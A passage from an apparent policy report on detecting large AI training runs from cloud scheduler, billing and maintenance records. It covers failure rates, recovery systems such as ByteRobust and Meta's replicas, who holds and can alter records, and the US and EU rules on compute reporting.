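The rates are based on counts of different things, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the rate does not tend to rise with the number of nodes, which supports the assumption that *r* is roughly independent of *N*, at least up to 4,000 nodes. Apart from OPT-175B, the rates fall between 2.3 and about 6, so 2.3 and 6.5 are reasonable low and high values for a prediction.

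A run on 2,048 nodes for 60 days uses 122,880 node-days. It would restart about 280 times at 2.3 failures per 1,000 node-days, and about 800 times at 6.5. If failures are independent, the count at the lower rate would usually fall between 250 and 320, so chance matters much less than the choice of rate. Planned stops, if they were as frequent as in Llama 3's run, would add about 50 restarts.

The invented 30-day run described earlier had 11 interruptions in total, which is unrealistically few. A run of its size would have about 100 failures even at the lower rate.

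The formula also predicts that, at the lower rate, the average attempt on 2,048 nodes lasts 5.1 hours and half of all attempts end within three and a half hours. The longest of 280 attempts would probably last about 32 hours at the lower rate and about 13 hours at the higher rate. A seven-day job limit would therefore hardly ever end an attempt at this size, although it matters a good deal for runs on 60 nodes or fewer.

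The operator's settings affect how these restarts appear in the records. By default, Slurm automatically requeues a job up to five times, so each job number can cover six attempts. At that limit, 280 restarts would need at least 47 job numbers, unless an administrator kept releasing the jobs held at the limit. With a higher limit, almost the whole run could have one job number.

An investigator can also infer how a job handles failures from an absence of restarts. At the lower rate, 2,048 nodes should have about 33 failures in a week, and about three even if they were ten times as reliable as Meta's. A single attempt that holds all of them for a week is therefore almost certainly not a program that restarts as a whole after every failure. Either the training software recovers without a new attempt, or the parts of the job do not depend on one another.

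### Why the recorded state often misstates the cause

Slurm records how a job ended from the scheduler's side, and the same hardware fault can produce several different states.

| What happened | Likely state |
|---|---|
| A server lost contact with the scheduler | NODE_FAIL |
| A GPU error crashed the training program | FAILED |
| One GPU stalled, the others waited, and an engineer stopped the job | CANCELLED |
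| One GPU stalled and nobody noticed before the time limit | TIMEOUT |
| The program crashed, but the last command in the user's script succeeded | COMPLETED |
| A larger job restarted after a fault and took this job's nodes | PREEMPTED |

Slurm can record a crashed run as COMPLETED because it takes a batch job's exit code from the submission script, which normally returns the code of its last command. If the training program crashes and the script then successfully copies log files, Slurm receives an exit code of zero. *Application Failures and Machine Computational Efficiency* (2026) warns that exit status can be unreliable for this reason. It adds that some of the best information about faults is in the program's output files, which users don't necessarily share with the people who run the machine.

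Stalls are especially hard to classify. In the Llama 3 run, a failed GPU or a broken link inside a server often stalled the job without a clear error code, so Meta built software to detect the stall and end the job after a timeout. The 61 communication timeouts in Meta's newer data are similar symptoms, and the underlying fault could have been in a GPU, a cable or the software.

A large job also has thousands of processes, and the scheduler has to summarize how they all ended in one state. *GPUAlert* describes failures in which some processes exit with a meaningful code while others hang. The job's state may then reflect whichever process ended first, or the command someone used to kill the rest. Kubernetes operators have a similar problem. In *MoFa*'s recovery scheme, the scheduler detects failures of unknown cause from exit codes, which show that training ended abnormally but not why.

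Researchers can improve on the recorded state by comparing it with hardware logs. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a study of A100 and H100 failures, counts a job as "GPU-failed" if a GPU error occurred within 20 seconds before the job failed. This rule finds hardware faults that Slurm would mark only as FAILED, but it can wrongly include a job that crashed for another reason just after a harmless error. It can also miss slow failures. Meta's new system for 100,000 GPUs, for example, waits 60 seconds before treating a silent GPU as failed, so a job that stopped after such a wait would fall outside the 20-second window.

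A scheduler has to assign a state as soon as a job ends, but finding the cause of a failure often takes much longer, even for people with full access to the job. *L4* (2025) studied failures in language-model training jobs that used an average of 941 accelerators, and found that 89.9% of cases required detailed manual analysis of the training logs. Silent data corruption is especially hard to diagnose. Salpekar and colleagues traced the 37 interruptions from numerical errors to only seven servers, in investigations that took from several hours to several days. In one case, the only visible damage was in 32 consecutive parameters out of two trillion.

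The scheduler's record of node outages can correct some of these errors. If a job ends as FAILED and one of its nodes goes out of service a few minutes later, a hardware fault is the most likely explanation. But an operator may delete outage records long before job records, as in Slurm's sample configuration. Without the outage records, an investigator can still count the restarts with some confidence, but can't reliably tell which were caused by hardware faults, software crashes or deliberate stops.

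## Restarts and changes of size that the scheduler does not see

Counting restarts from scheduler records works only if each failure ends a job attempt. Some large AI companies now recover from many failures without ending the job, so the scheduler records one uninterrupted run.

### Four ways to resume training

After a failure, operators can requeue the whole job, which means giving up all its machines and waiting for a full set again. They can also keep the allocation and replace only the broken machine, or restart the training processes on the same machines if the hardware still works. A fourth option is to continue with fewer machines and add the missing ones later.

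| Recovery | Slurm | Kubernetes |
|---|---|---|
| Requeue the whole job | A new row with its own start time and node list | New pods, and a higher restart count if JobSet manages the job |
| Replace one machine | Nothing, or a change of size if the failed node leaves the job | One pod disappears and another takes its place |
| Restart processes in place | Nothing, or a new step under the same job | Nothing, or a higher restart count on each pod |
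| Continue with fewer machines | A change of size, if the job gives up the nodes | A lower number of active pods |

Requeueing is slow because every machine has to start again, even if only one broke. *TrainMover*, a paper by researchers at Alibaba and two universities, reports that restarts took an average of 6.5 minutes for production jobs on 8,192 GPUs at a large cloud provider. Stopping the job took half a minute and rescheduling it took a minute and a half. The remaining time was spent loading the checkpoint, connecting the GPUs and warming up the software. A scheduler would record most of those four and a half minutes as normal running time.

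### Restarting on the same machines

*Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses the term "hardware-operable failure" for a failure in which training processes crash or hang but the same GPUs can run them again without a reset or repair. For example, a GPU may confine a memory error to one program, or a network link may drop and come back.

Estimates of how many failures a restart can fix differ widely. Restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance, while a study of 256 GPUs found that process restarts could resolve 73%. ByteDance's figure is the better guide to frontier runs because each of those jobs used at least 9,600 GPUs. It may understate the share that restarts could fix, since ByteDance also replaced machines that might have been usable.

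Leto is a research system that makes such restarts faster. A separate process on each node holds the model's state in memory, and a second copy of the training program runs on standby. If the active program crashes, the copy takes over using the state in memory instead of loading a checkpoint. On clusters of 6 and 72 GPUs, Leto recovered 3.6 to 6.5 times as fast as the best checkpoint-based systems that Kim and colleagues tested.

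Whether Slurm records an in-place restart depends on how the program starts again. If the batch script calls srun again, Slurm records the restart as a new step. If a supervising program on each node restarts the training processes, srun keeps running and Slurm adds no step.

Slurm's DerivedExitCode field can reveal failed steps even when the job ended normally. SchedMD defines it as the highest exit code that any of the job's steps returned, so if it is non-zero and the job's own exit code is zero, at least one step failed. Slurm allows this field to be changed afterwards, so it is not firm evidence of a failure.

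### Keeping spare machines ready

A warm standby is a spare machine that operators keep ready to replace a failed one without a new allocation. According to *TrainMover*, Alibaba reserves 6% of the GPUs in each network segment as backups, and Google keeps spare blocks of TPUs. Operators prefer replacing a failed machine to running with fewer because they tune the layout of a large run to a particular number of GPUs. Spreading the same work over fewer GPUs can slow the run or exhaust their memory.

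*TrainMover* prepares a standby machine by running practice training steps on it, with recorded data in place of messages from other machines. Swapping in the standby interrupts training for about 20 seconds on 1,024 GPUs. For planned maintenance, the new machine prepares while the old one is still training, so the customer briefly holds more machines than the run uses.

*PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar method for public supercomputers, where a failed job may have to rejoin a crowded queue. At every step, the software copies the optimizer's state to another node. When a node fails, it catches the error before it reaches the job manager, keeps the healthy nodes and brings in a reserved spare. Recovery took under 40 seconds in tests on up to 512 GPUs.

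Xie and colleagues simulated failures by stopping processes and triggering errors. A real node crash is harder to hide from Slurm, which checks the nodes and normally ends a job when one fails. The National Laboratory of the Rockies' *How to handle compute node failures* recommends the `--no-kill` option for jobs that can survive losing a node. Slurm then removes the failed node from the job, which should create a record in the RESIZING state. A 2,048-node run with 20 spares would appear to shrink from 2,068 nodes to 2,067, then 2,066 and so on as nodes failed. Because sacct by default shows size changes but hides earlier requeued attempts, these failures could be easier to find than ordinary restarts.

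The spares would also run out. At the lower failure rate used earlier, a 2,048-node run has about 4.7 failures a day, so 20 spares would last about four days if each failure needed a new machine. A running Slurm job can't take on more nodes, so the customer would then have to start a new attempt or train on fewer nodes.

### ByteDance's ByteRobust

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* describes ByteRobust, a system that combines in-place restarts with warm standbys. A controller runs outside the training job, and an agent in each pod reports to it. The system tries cheap and common remedies first:

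1. Agents check the network every 30 seconds, the GPUs every 10 seconds and the operating system every 2 seconds.
2. If a check clearly identifies a faulty machine, the controller stops training, removes the machine and brings in a standby.
3. If the cause is unclear, the controller pauses training and tests the machines. It removes any that fail.
4. If all of them pass, it restarts training on the same machines.
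5. If training fails again, it returns to an earlier version of the training code.
6. If that also fails, it divides the machines into groups in two different ways and reruns a smaller version of the training on each group. The faulty machine is the one that belongs to a failing group both times.

In ByteDance's 19 large jobs, removing machines after real-time checks resolved 32.5% of failures. Returning to earlier code resolved another 9.2%, and only 1.2% needed the group tests.

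A hung job produces no error message, so ByteRobust compares which functions the processes on each machine are running. If some machines differ from the majority, it replaces the whole group they belong to. In a job on 9,600 GPUs, that can mean replacing eight machines when only one or two are faulty.

#### Code changes and standbys

Engineers keep changing a model's training code during a run. In three months of records covering 778,135 jobs, ByteDance counted about 55,400 incidents, 17% of which were deliberate restarts to change code or data. ByteDance's ByteRobust system applies such changes without rebuilding the pods. Urgent fixes stop training immediately. Less urgent ones wait for the next failure, or for 24 hours by default, so one interruption can be both a hardware failure and a planned update. ByteRobust saves each code change in a database, which gives ByteDance a history of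 the run that its scheduler lacks.

ByteRobust decides how many standby machines to keep by estimating how often each machine fails and calculating how many are likely to fail at once. It keeps enough to cover 99% of cases, which came to four standbys for a job on 1,024 machines. Each standby has already installed its software and passed its checks, and it stays in a low-power state until the controller wakes it.

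ByteDance compared requeueing with in-place updates on a test cluster of 1,024 machines, each with 16 L20 GPUs. The times below cover five code changes, measured from the request until training resumed.

| GPUs | Requeue the whole job | Update in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 454 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 4,096 | 545 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8,192 | 635 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 16,384 | 768 seconds | 65 seconds |

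Updating in place was 10 to 12 times as fast, and the advantage grew slightly with scale.

#### Two production runs

ByteDance also used the system for two production runs on 9,600 GPUs of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. One run lasted three months and trained a dense model with more than 70 billion parameters, all of which it uses for every token. The other lasted one month and trained a mixture-of-experts model with more than 200 billion parameters, only some of which it uses for each token.

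| How ByteRobust resolved the incident | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model | Did the machines change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced a machine after automatic checks | 128 | 71 | Yes |
| Replaced a group after comparing processes | 15 | 9 | Yes |
| Applied a code or data change in place | 20 | 31 | No |
| Returned to earlier code | 12 | 14 | No |
| Total | 175 | 125 | |

Effective training time was as high as 97%. A 3% loss over three months is about 65 hours, or 22 minutes for each of the dense run's 175 incidents. Since a restart takes about a minute, most of the loss probably came from finding faults and repeating work. The job still held its machines, so a scheduler would count those hours as normal use.

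The counts may be incomplete. They have no row for restarts on the same machines without a code change, although such restarts resolved 22.7% of failures across the 19 large jobs. The dense run's 175 incidents also amount to 1.6 per 1,000 node-days, a lower rate than any in the earlier comparison of runs.

A scheduler could have recorded the 143 incidents in the dense run that changed the machines, but probably not the other 32. In the mixture-of-experts run, 45 of the 125 incidents left the machines unchanged. Only the training system would have a record of these, or of why training stopped and which step it resumed from.

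Even the machine replacements would be hard to date from pod records. A standby machine's pod exists before the failure, so its start time shows when ByteDance refilled the standby pool, not when the machine joined the run. The time when the failed pod was removed is a better guide. An investigator would also need ByteDance's help to read the records, because the company uses its own scheduler and has replaced the standard Kubernetes database.

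### Meta's replicas for 100,000 GPUs

With ByteRobust, all the machines still stop when one fails. Salpekar and colleagues at Meta designed a method that keeps most of the machines running. It divides the run into replicas, each with a complete copy of the model and its own share of the data. All the GPUs in a replica depend on one another, but the replicas only need to exchange gradients, the calculated changes to the parameters, during each step.

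In a test on about 98,000 H100s, Meta used 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs across four buildings. Using more, smaller replicas would reduce the loss from each failure, but every replica has to hold the model's full state, which takes up memory. Meta has settled on 10 to 20 replicas.

If a GPU fails, the other replicas wait up to 60 seconds for it, then drop its replica and continue without it. The failed replica gets a replacement GPU, restarts all its processes and rejoins as follows:

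1. At the start of each step, every replica reports the number of the step it is about to train.
2. The replicas with the highest number, say 100, train that step. A replica that has only reached step 96 copies their state from the end of step 99.
3. At the end of step 100, the healthy replicas send their gradients and the returning replica sends zeros.
4. Every replica applies the same combined gradients, so all of them have the same parameters and can train step 101 together.

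#### The gain in effective training time

Salpekar and colleagues report that the method cuts the stall from each failure from 10 minutes to 3 and raises effective training time from 44% to 80%. Only the stalls come from the full-scale test. The percentages are calculations that assume one failure every 18 minutes. With replicas, the run would train at full strength for 8 of those minutes, use 11 of its 12 replicas for 7 minutes and stop for 3:

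(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 ≈ 80%

The formula in the paper has 11/18 instead of 11/12, which would give 68%, but this is evidently a misprint.

The figure of three minutes for the total stall is more doubtful. When Meta killed a replica in a full-scale test, the run stalled for about three minutes, then for another 100 seconds when the replica rejoined. The total of about 4.7 minutes would lower effective training time to 72%. Meta traced 90 seconds of the first stall to a software bug and a system that smooths changes in power use. It had fixed the bug and found a solution for the other problem, which should bring the total close to three minutes, but it had not repeated the test.

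The 44% for ordinary training is probably too high, because it leaves out repeated work. Xie and colleagues point out that a run that saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, at 20 seconds a step, repeats about 17 minutes of work after an average failure. With only eight minutes of training between failures, an ordinary run would rarely reach its next checkpoint, so it would have to save much more often. Meta's returning replicas avoid repeating work by copying the current state from the other replicas.

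Dropping a replica also reduces the amount of data in each step, which could affect the model. Salpekar and colleagues trained smaller models on 256 GPUs while repeatedly removing replicas. The losses fluctuated briefly, but the final models were about as good as those trained without failures. Meta has not shown this for a complete run at full scale.

### One job or twelve

Salpekar and colleagues don't say whether the scheduler treats the replicas as one job or several, but the choice would greatly change the records. A run like Meta's that lasted 60 days, with a failure every 18 minutes, would have 4,800 failures.

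| Arrangement | What the scheduler would record |
|---|---|
| One job that restarts as a whole | 4,800 restarts of a job with 98,304 GPUs |
| One job that replaces machines internally | One long attempt, with changes to its machines |
| Twelve jobs, one per replica | About 400 restarts of each job with 8,192 GPUs |

In the last case, each replica would run for an average of 3.6 hours between restarts, and the other 11 jobs would continue while it restarted. The records would look much like those of 12 separate training runs, and the procedure described earlier for joining jobs into a run would not join them.

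The whole run would perform about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations if each GPU ran at the 450 trillion operations per second that Meta measured and effective training time were 80%. That total exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold in the revoked US executive order, but each replica's share would be about 1.5 × 10²⁵.

As with the run split into 16 jobs earlier, the main clue would be simultaneous jobs of the same size from one customer, but these could also be separate experiments. If each building had its own scheduler, an investigator would also have to combine records from several databases. Network traffic could show whether the jobs belong to one run, since replicas exchange large amounts of data at every step and separate experiments don't.

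### How schedulers record a change of size

Elastic resizing means changing the number of machines while a run continues. According to its documentation, Slurm can shrink a running job but not expand it. A user can specify a new number of nodes or name the ones to keep. The record for the new size looks like a fresh submission and restart, but the RESIZING state on the previous record and the unchanged OriginalSLUID show that the same job continued.

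Slurm could once expand jobs too. Pinto (2023), in *Salloc expand feature*, a message to Slurm's user mailing list, asks why the developers removed this feature from the documentation in October 2021 after about ten years. A record of one job growing from 512 to 1,024 nodes, as in the earlier example, would therefore most likely come from an older version. On a current version, a run can grow by restarting with a larger request or by adding a second job.

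A Kubernetes user or controller can change the number of pods that a Job runs in parallel. The Job object contains only the current number, so an investigator would need a detailed audit log to find earlier ones. Similarly, a controller can change a pod group's minimum count during a run, and the object then shows only the new value.

Kueue, the add-on that holds jobs until there is quota for them, also offers partial admission, which lets it start a Job with fewer pods than requested if the Job's author states an acceptable minimum. The Workload object then records both the requested and admitted numbers of pods. These show that the job started below its full size, but not whether its size changed later.

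These differences affect estimates of computation. If a Slurm job spends 20 days on 2,048 nodes and 10 days on 1,792, its two records give the correct total of 58,880 node-days. An investigator who had only the final size from Kubernetes and assumed it applied for all 30 days would get 53,760, about 9% too low.

### Elastic training in production

Google has described using a form of elastic training for Gemini, its main family of AI models. Google's report on Gemini 2.5, quoted by Salpekar and colleagues, says the system "automatically continues training with fewer slices of TPU chips" after a local failure. A slice is a group of closely connected TPUs. The report is stronger evidence of production use than Meta's single test, but the quotation doesn't show what Google's scheduler records.

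According to *TrainMover*, no asynchronous training system, in which machines do not have to stay in step, was known to be running in production at scale. That doesn't necessarily conflict with Google's account, because the remaining slices could still train in step with one another.

Changing a run's size isn't always faster than restarting it. *TrainMover* reports tests of two research systems, Oobleck and Parcae, on 32 GPUs. Removing a machine took 57 seconds with Oobleck and 21 with Parcae, while adding one took more than 100 seconds with Oobleck and more than 200 with Parcae. Starting an ordinary training job from scratch took about 100 seconds. *SPARe* (2026), a research design for more than 100,000 GPUs, avoids most replacements by giving groups of machines overlapping shares of the data, so if one group fails, others already have the data to take over its work.

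Some cloud tools still rely on requeueing. AWS's *Scenario 2* covers jobs on a single spot instance, a cheaper rented machine that AWS can take back at short notice. When AWS takes the machine back, Slurm records NODE_FAIL and requeues the job unless the user has turned requeueing off. The page doesn't cover large training runs, but it shows that restarts on rented cloud machines can still appear in the scheduler's records.

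### What is left of the restart pattern

Restarts are becoming a less reliable sign of training, especially at the largest scale. Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs achieved 95–97% effective training time with ordinary synchronous recovery, so a more complicated recovery method would have helped little, but it would help much more at 100,000 GPUs. A search for jobs that restart several times a day could therefore find medium-sized runs and miss the largest.

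Many failures will still require new hardware. The earlier estimate for a 60-day run on 2,048 nodes was about 280 failures at the lower rate. About 216 of these would need another remedy, usually a new machine, if in-place restarts resolved 22.7% of them, and about 76 would if restarts resolved 73%. These replacements may appear as changed node lists, nodes that went out of service or new pods.

A cloud provider may also have its own health checks and repair records. A customer can hide a training restart, but in a rented cluster the provider usually still has to repair or replace a broken server. Automatic checks make these records harder to interpret because they may remove a machine before it fails or replace healthy machines along with a faulty one.

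Replacing a machine is also weaker evidence of training than restarting a whole job, because the nodes that keep running when one fails might be answering users' requests independently. Power measurements could help tell training from serving, because the GPUs in a synchronous training run all pause together. At Meta's scale, these pauses change power use so much that the company built a system to smooth out the changes.

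The total allocation doesn't depend on the recovery method. ByteDance's run held 9,600 GPUs for three months, which is about 20.7 million accelerator-hours whether its scheduler recorded 175 interruptions or none. At the H100's peak 16-bit speed, the run could have performed at most about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, or about twice that with 8-bit arithmetic.

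## Who holds the records

Three separate systems can record a training run on rented machines. The customer's scheduler records who submitted each job, which nodes it used and how it ended. The provider's allocation and billing system records which machines the customer had, and for how long. The provider's maintenance log records which machines failed and what replaced them.

The invented 512-node job described earlier lost node n0207 on 7 March and restarted two minutes later with node n0513 in its place. The scheduler would record two attempts. If the customer was renting 520 nodes for all of March, the billing system would record 520 nodes for 31 days, with no sign of the failure. The maintenance log would record a fault in one machine and its later replacement, but not that 511 healthy nodes had stopped at the same moment.

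### Who can read each layer

| Arrangement | Scheduler records | Allocation and billing records | Maintenance records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual machines with the customer's own Slurm | Customer | Provider and customer | Provider, which may share them with the customer |
| Managed scheduler | Customer, on a system that the provider runs | Provider and customer | Provider, which may share them with the customer |
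| Bare-metal servers rented whole | Customer | Provider and customer | Provider for repairs, customer for many of the faults that led to them |
| Site leased for years | Tenant | Landlord for space and power, tenant for the machines | Whoever repairs the machines |
| Developer's own data centre | Developer | Developer, if it keeps internal accounts | Developer |

When a customer installs Slurm on virtual machines, which are software-defined computers running on the provider's hardware, the customer normally sets up the accounting database too. AWS's ParallelCluster tool installs Slurm, but the customer has to supply the database's address and password and manage the accounting entries. In an older Microsoft guide for Azure, the customer also sets up the database. The records may therefore be stored on the provider's disks while only the customer has the password.

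On Amazon SageMaker HyperPod, AWS's service for AI training clusters, AWS creates and repairs the machines, but customers can still manage their own accounting databases, according to AWS's *Announcing multi-head node support in Slurm for Amazon SageMaker HyperPod clusters* (2025). AWS also writes the part of Slurm's configuration that names the nodes and the partitions, which are groups of nodes with their own queues. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports API-driven Slurm configuration* (2026) describes an option under which AWS checks whether the customer has since changed that grouping. AWS can therefore know how a customer grouped its nodes without knowing which jobs ran on them.

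AWS's *SageMaker HyperPod cluster events reference* lists the events the service logs, which cover creating, rebooting, updating, replacing and deleting machines. Each event has a time and usually a machine's identifier. Separate health events give the reason for a fault and the repair. None of the listed events marks the start or end of a Slurm job.

With a managed scheduler, the provider runs the scheduling software as well. AWS's managed Slurm service has included the accounting database since May 2025, according to AWS (2025), but the customer has to turn accounting on. In *Introducing managed accounting for AWS Parallel Computing Service*, Torabi, Mathur and Ihli show the customer querying the records from a root account, which has full administrative rights. AWS charges for storing the records, so a customer saves money by keeping fewer.

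CoreWeave, an American cloud company that specialises in GPUs, offers Slurm on Kubernetes. Customers can deploy Slurm and its database themselves or have CoreWeave deploy and maintain both. In the managed version, both still run inside the customer's own Kubernetes cluster, according to CoreWeave's *SUNK Self-Service*. CoreWeave's controlling software runs outside that cluster and manages its general health, but the customer is responsible for monitoring individual jobs. CoreWeave says that accounting is on by default in its Slurm, but that customers can send the records to a database elsewhere.

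On Google Kubernetes Engine, Google holds the records because it runs the control plane, the central part of Kubernetes that stores the job and pod objects. But if the customer adds Slurm or another scheduler that runs many jobs in the same long-lived pods, those objects describe only the pods.

A bare-metal customer rents whole physical servers and installs all the software on them. The provider doesn't run a hypervisor, the software that divides a server into virtual machines and lets a provider measure their activity. The provider can still meter power and network traffic from outside the server, but it may learn of a fault only when the customer reports it or a remote check fails.

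The owner of a leased site may not know how many accelerators the tenant has installed. If an eight-GPU node draws about 10 kilowatts, a steady load of 20 megawatts could come from about 2,000 nodes. That estimate depends on the type of chip and how heavily the tenant uses it.

A developer that owns its data centre holds all three layers of records, so no independent company can confirm them. Heim and colleagues argue that oversight of cloud providers should extend to such developers, so that they can't avoid it by treating their computing as an internal service. A regulator would have to ask the developer for the records and compare them with outside evidence, such as chip purchases and electricity bills.

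### When one fault appears in two layers

HyperPod's documentation shows how the scheduler's records and the maintenance log can fit together. AWS's *Automatic node recovery and auto-resume* describes what happens when both of those functions are on:

1. A monitoring program detects a hardware fault and marks the node so that it will accept no new jobs.
2. The node stays in the cluster until every job on it has ended.
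3. AWS replaces the node.
4. If the training program stopped with an error and its user had chosen automatic resumption, it restarts from the last checkpoint.

Without automatic resumption, the job ends and someone has to submit it again. If Slurm manages the GPUs as separate resources, it typically doesn't allow a replacement node to join an existing allocation, so AWS requeues the whole job. Slurm can therefore record the same fault as a repeated step, a new attempt or a new job, depending on the customer's settings. AWS's log would show a replaced machine each time.

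Because AWS waits for jobs to end before replacing a node, its maintenance log also gives indirect evidence of the scheduler's activity. If AWS replaces a node two days after detecting a fault, a job may have kept running on it in the meantime. If the replacement starts within minutes, either the node was idle or its job stopped quickly. This is weak evidence by itself, since a shortage of spare machines can also delay a replacement. In the sample event in AWS's reference, AWS could not create a server with eight H100s because it had none available.

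### What a year-long reservation conceals

Heim and colleagues note that providers bill on-demand machines for periods as short as seconds or hours, while reservations last for days or months. If a customer rents 500 nodes for each job and returns them afterwards, the billing records resemble scheduler records, but a year-long reservation of the same nodes leaves only one entry. Companies that need thousands of accelerators have good reason to reserve them, because they can't count on finding that many free.

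Suppose a customer reserves 2,048 nodes (16,384 H100s) for a year, or about 144 million accelerator-hours. If each GPU ran at 400 trillion operations per second without interruption, together they would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows four ways to use this capacity.

| Use of the reservation | Operations in the largest training run | Above the EU's 10²⁵ threshold? | Above the revoked US threshold of 10²⁶? |
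|---|---|---|---|
| One training run | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| Five equal runs, one after another | 4.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes | No |
| 200 equal experiments | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | No | No |
| A service that answers users' requests | None | No | No |

The invoice would be the same in all four cases. Scheduler records would distinguish the single run from the 200 experiments if someone could link the run's jobs. They would be less useful for distinguishing the single run from the service, because a large service can also hold thousands of accelerators for months.

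Maintenance records would not settle the matter either. At 2.3 failures per 1,000 node-days, the 2,048 nodes would have about 1,700 failures in the year. The number might vary somewhat with how heavily the machines were used, but a busy inference service also wears out GPUs.

The reservation identifies a customer who had enough computing power for a run above either threshold. A smaller reservation can rule out such a run if the provider knows that the customer had no machines elsewhere. A single provider can seldom know this because, as Ansari points out, its data does not cover other providers or machines that customers own.

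### What providers collect and how easily customers could falsify it

Heim and colleagues sorted providers' data into five categories, using published privacy policies and interviews with six commercial providers conducted between October 2023 and February 2024. The table summarizes their findings.

| Category | Examples | Did providers already collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
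| Customer information | Name, billing address, payment card, IP address | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing-related technical data | Hardware requested, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
| Cluster-level technical data | Power use, network traffic between nodes | Yes | Partly, by changing how the work runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Node-level technical data | How busy the accelerators and their memory are | Some providers did | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
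| Workload-level data | Code, training data, training settings | No | Not rated, because providers generally can't keep or inspect it |

The strong rating for billing data covers the quantity of hardware but not the customer's identity. If one developer rents through four shell companies, all four invoices can be right about the number of GPU-hours and wrong about who used them. Adding up a run's computation across accounts therefore depends on customer information, which is among the easiest data to falsify.

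Heim and colleagues' table has no separate row for scheduler records. A list of the nodes a job used resembles cluster-level data, but the command used to submit the job can reveal the training program and its settings, which they class as workload data. Their finding that record keeping is "highly feasible" therefore doesn't establish that providers can obtain job histories.

Since those interviews, providers have taken over more of the running of schedulers and repair of clusters. AWS introduced a managed accounting database in 2025, and in September of that year it extended its health monitoring to HyperPod clusters that use Slurm. According to *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod announces health monitoring agent support for Slurm clusters* (2025), the monitoring runs continuously on every GPU node and can reboot or replace a faulty one automatically. Automatic monitoring makes the provider's maintenance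 log more complete than it would be if customers had to report each fault.

Providers are now more likely to host a customer's job history, but the customer can still decide how much of it to keep. Since March 2026, customers have been able to adjust privacy and retention settings in AWS's managed accounting, according to AWS (2026).

### Contracts, privacy and retention

A provider that hosts a database may have promised not to look inside it. AWS's *Data Privacy FAQs* rule out using customer content without the customer's agreement. Content includes the software and data that a customer sends to AWS and the results of the customer's computations. It excludes account information, such as names and billing details, and the labels, permissions and similar items used to manage AWS resources.

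A Slurm database that a customer installs on its own virtual machines appears to be customer content. This is less clear for the managed service, where AWS's software creates the rows but the customer writes the job names and commands. AWS's definition of customer content doesn't mention job records. A government that wanted them would probably first have to argue about whether they are customer content.

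The classification matters because AWS promises to resist some demands for content. It first tries to redirect the government to the customer, and it objects to orders it considers too broad. If AWS must comply, it notifies the customer unless the law forbids it. AWS also bars its staff from remote access to customer data unless the customer requests it, the law requires it or AWS needs it to prevent fraud and abuse. A provider might try to use the fraud and abuse exception for an investigation, but routine searches for training runs would be hard to justify under it.

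Google uses the term "Service Data" for information such as account details, payments, settings and technical details of how customers use its cloud. Google may disclose this data in response to legal process, or when it believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to protect the public from harm, as the law allows. Under certain agreements, Google processes Service Data for virtual machines and three other services only on the customer's instructions, according to Google Cloud. Google Kubernetes Engine is not one of those services.

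Google keeps most types of Service Data for up to 180 days. It may keep data longer if it needs the data for security or legal purposes, and it typically keeps billing information for at least five years for tax and accounting reasons. An investigator who asked about a run two years later could therefore expect to find billing records, but perhaps not the technical details that would help explain them. A subpoena can make Google keep data longer, but only if it arrives before Google deletes the data.

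Privacy law also affects what a provider can safely collect. A list of jobs with users' names can reveal when an individual employee worked, which makes it personal data in Europe under the General Data Protection Regulation. For many purposes, a provider could remove the user names and keep the account, node counts and times, though this would lose one of the clues for linking jobs.

### Altering or deleting the scheduler's database

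A customer that runs its own Slurm database can change the records in it. Niflheim's *Slurm database*, a setup guide from a cluster at the Technical University of Denmark, gives Slurm's database user full rights over the accounting data, including the right to grant access to others. Slurm needs broad rights, but anyone with that user's password could also delete a job or change its dates with ordinary database commands. The guide suggests a separate read-only account for people who only need to read the records. An inspector could use such an account to search the database without the risk of damaging it, but the customer could still have edited the records beforehand.

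Managed accounting makes records harder to edit directly if the customer has no access to the underlying database, but it doesn't prevent deletion. AWS lets customers set a general retention period for the records, with a minimum of one day, and change it without interrupting the cluster. A customer could delete old job records by shortening that period. If it did so just after AWS notified it of a government's demand, the timing would look suspicious, but the records could still be gone.

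Data from the provider's layers can expose a crude deletion. If a customer deletes the record of a 30-day job that used 2,048 nodes, Slurm's records will show those nodes as idle for a month, while power readings will show heavy use. Gaps in the job numbers are another clue, and Slurm's separate usage totals may no longer match the remaining job records.

Relabelling is harder to catch. A customer could replace the record of the large job with records of 200 small jobs on the same nodes over the same month. The accelerator-hours would still match the invoice, and the nodes would have been busy whenever Slurm's records showed them in use. Exposing the change would take evidence of how the nodes worked together, such as network traffic. A better safeguard is to copy each record, soon after Slurm writes it, to storage that the customer can't alter. Copying would not expose a run that the customer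 had split into small jobs from the start.

### Legal duties in the United States and the European Union

The main US and EU measures on large-scale AI computing do not require cloud providers to keep customers' scheduler records. The measures that came closest have lapsed or never took effect.

| Measure | What it covers | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Reports on large clusters and on foreign customers' training runs | Revoked in January 2025 |
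| US proposal on cloud customers (January 2024) | Identity checks, record keeping and reports of foreign customers' large training runs | Not adopted |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (January 2025) | Export licences for chips and some models, with warnings for cloud providers | Not enforced since May 2025 |
| US remote-access rule (November 2026) | Licences for advanced chips bound for data centres that serve certain foreign companies | Issued as an interim final rule |
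| EU AI Act | Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force, without a job-record duty for cloud providers |
| EU data-centre reporting | Energy use and other totals for each site | In force |

The executive order's cluster reports would have covered sites that had a fast internal network and could perform more than 10²⁰ operations per second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak, so a cluster the size of the one used for Llama 3 would have been exempt. The reports would have disclosed that a cluster existed and where it was, but not what jobs it ran.

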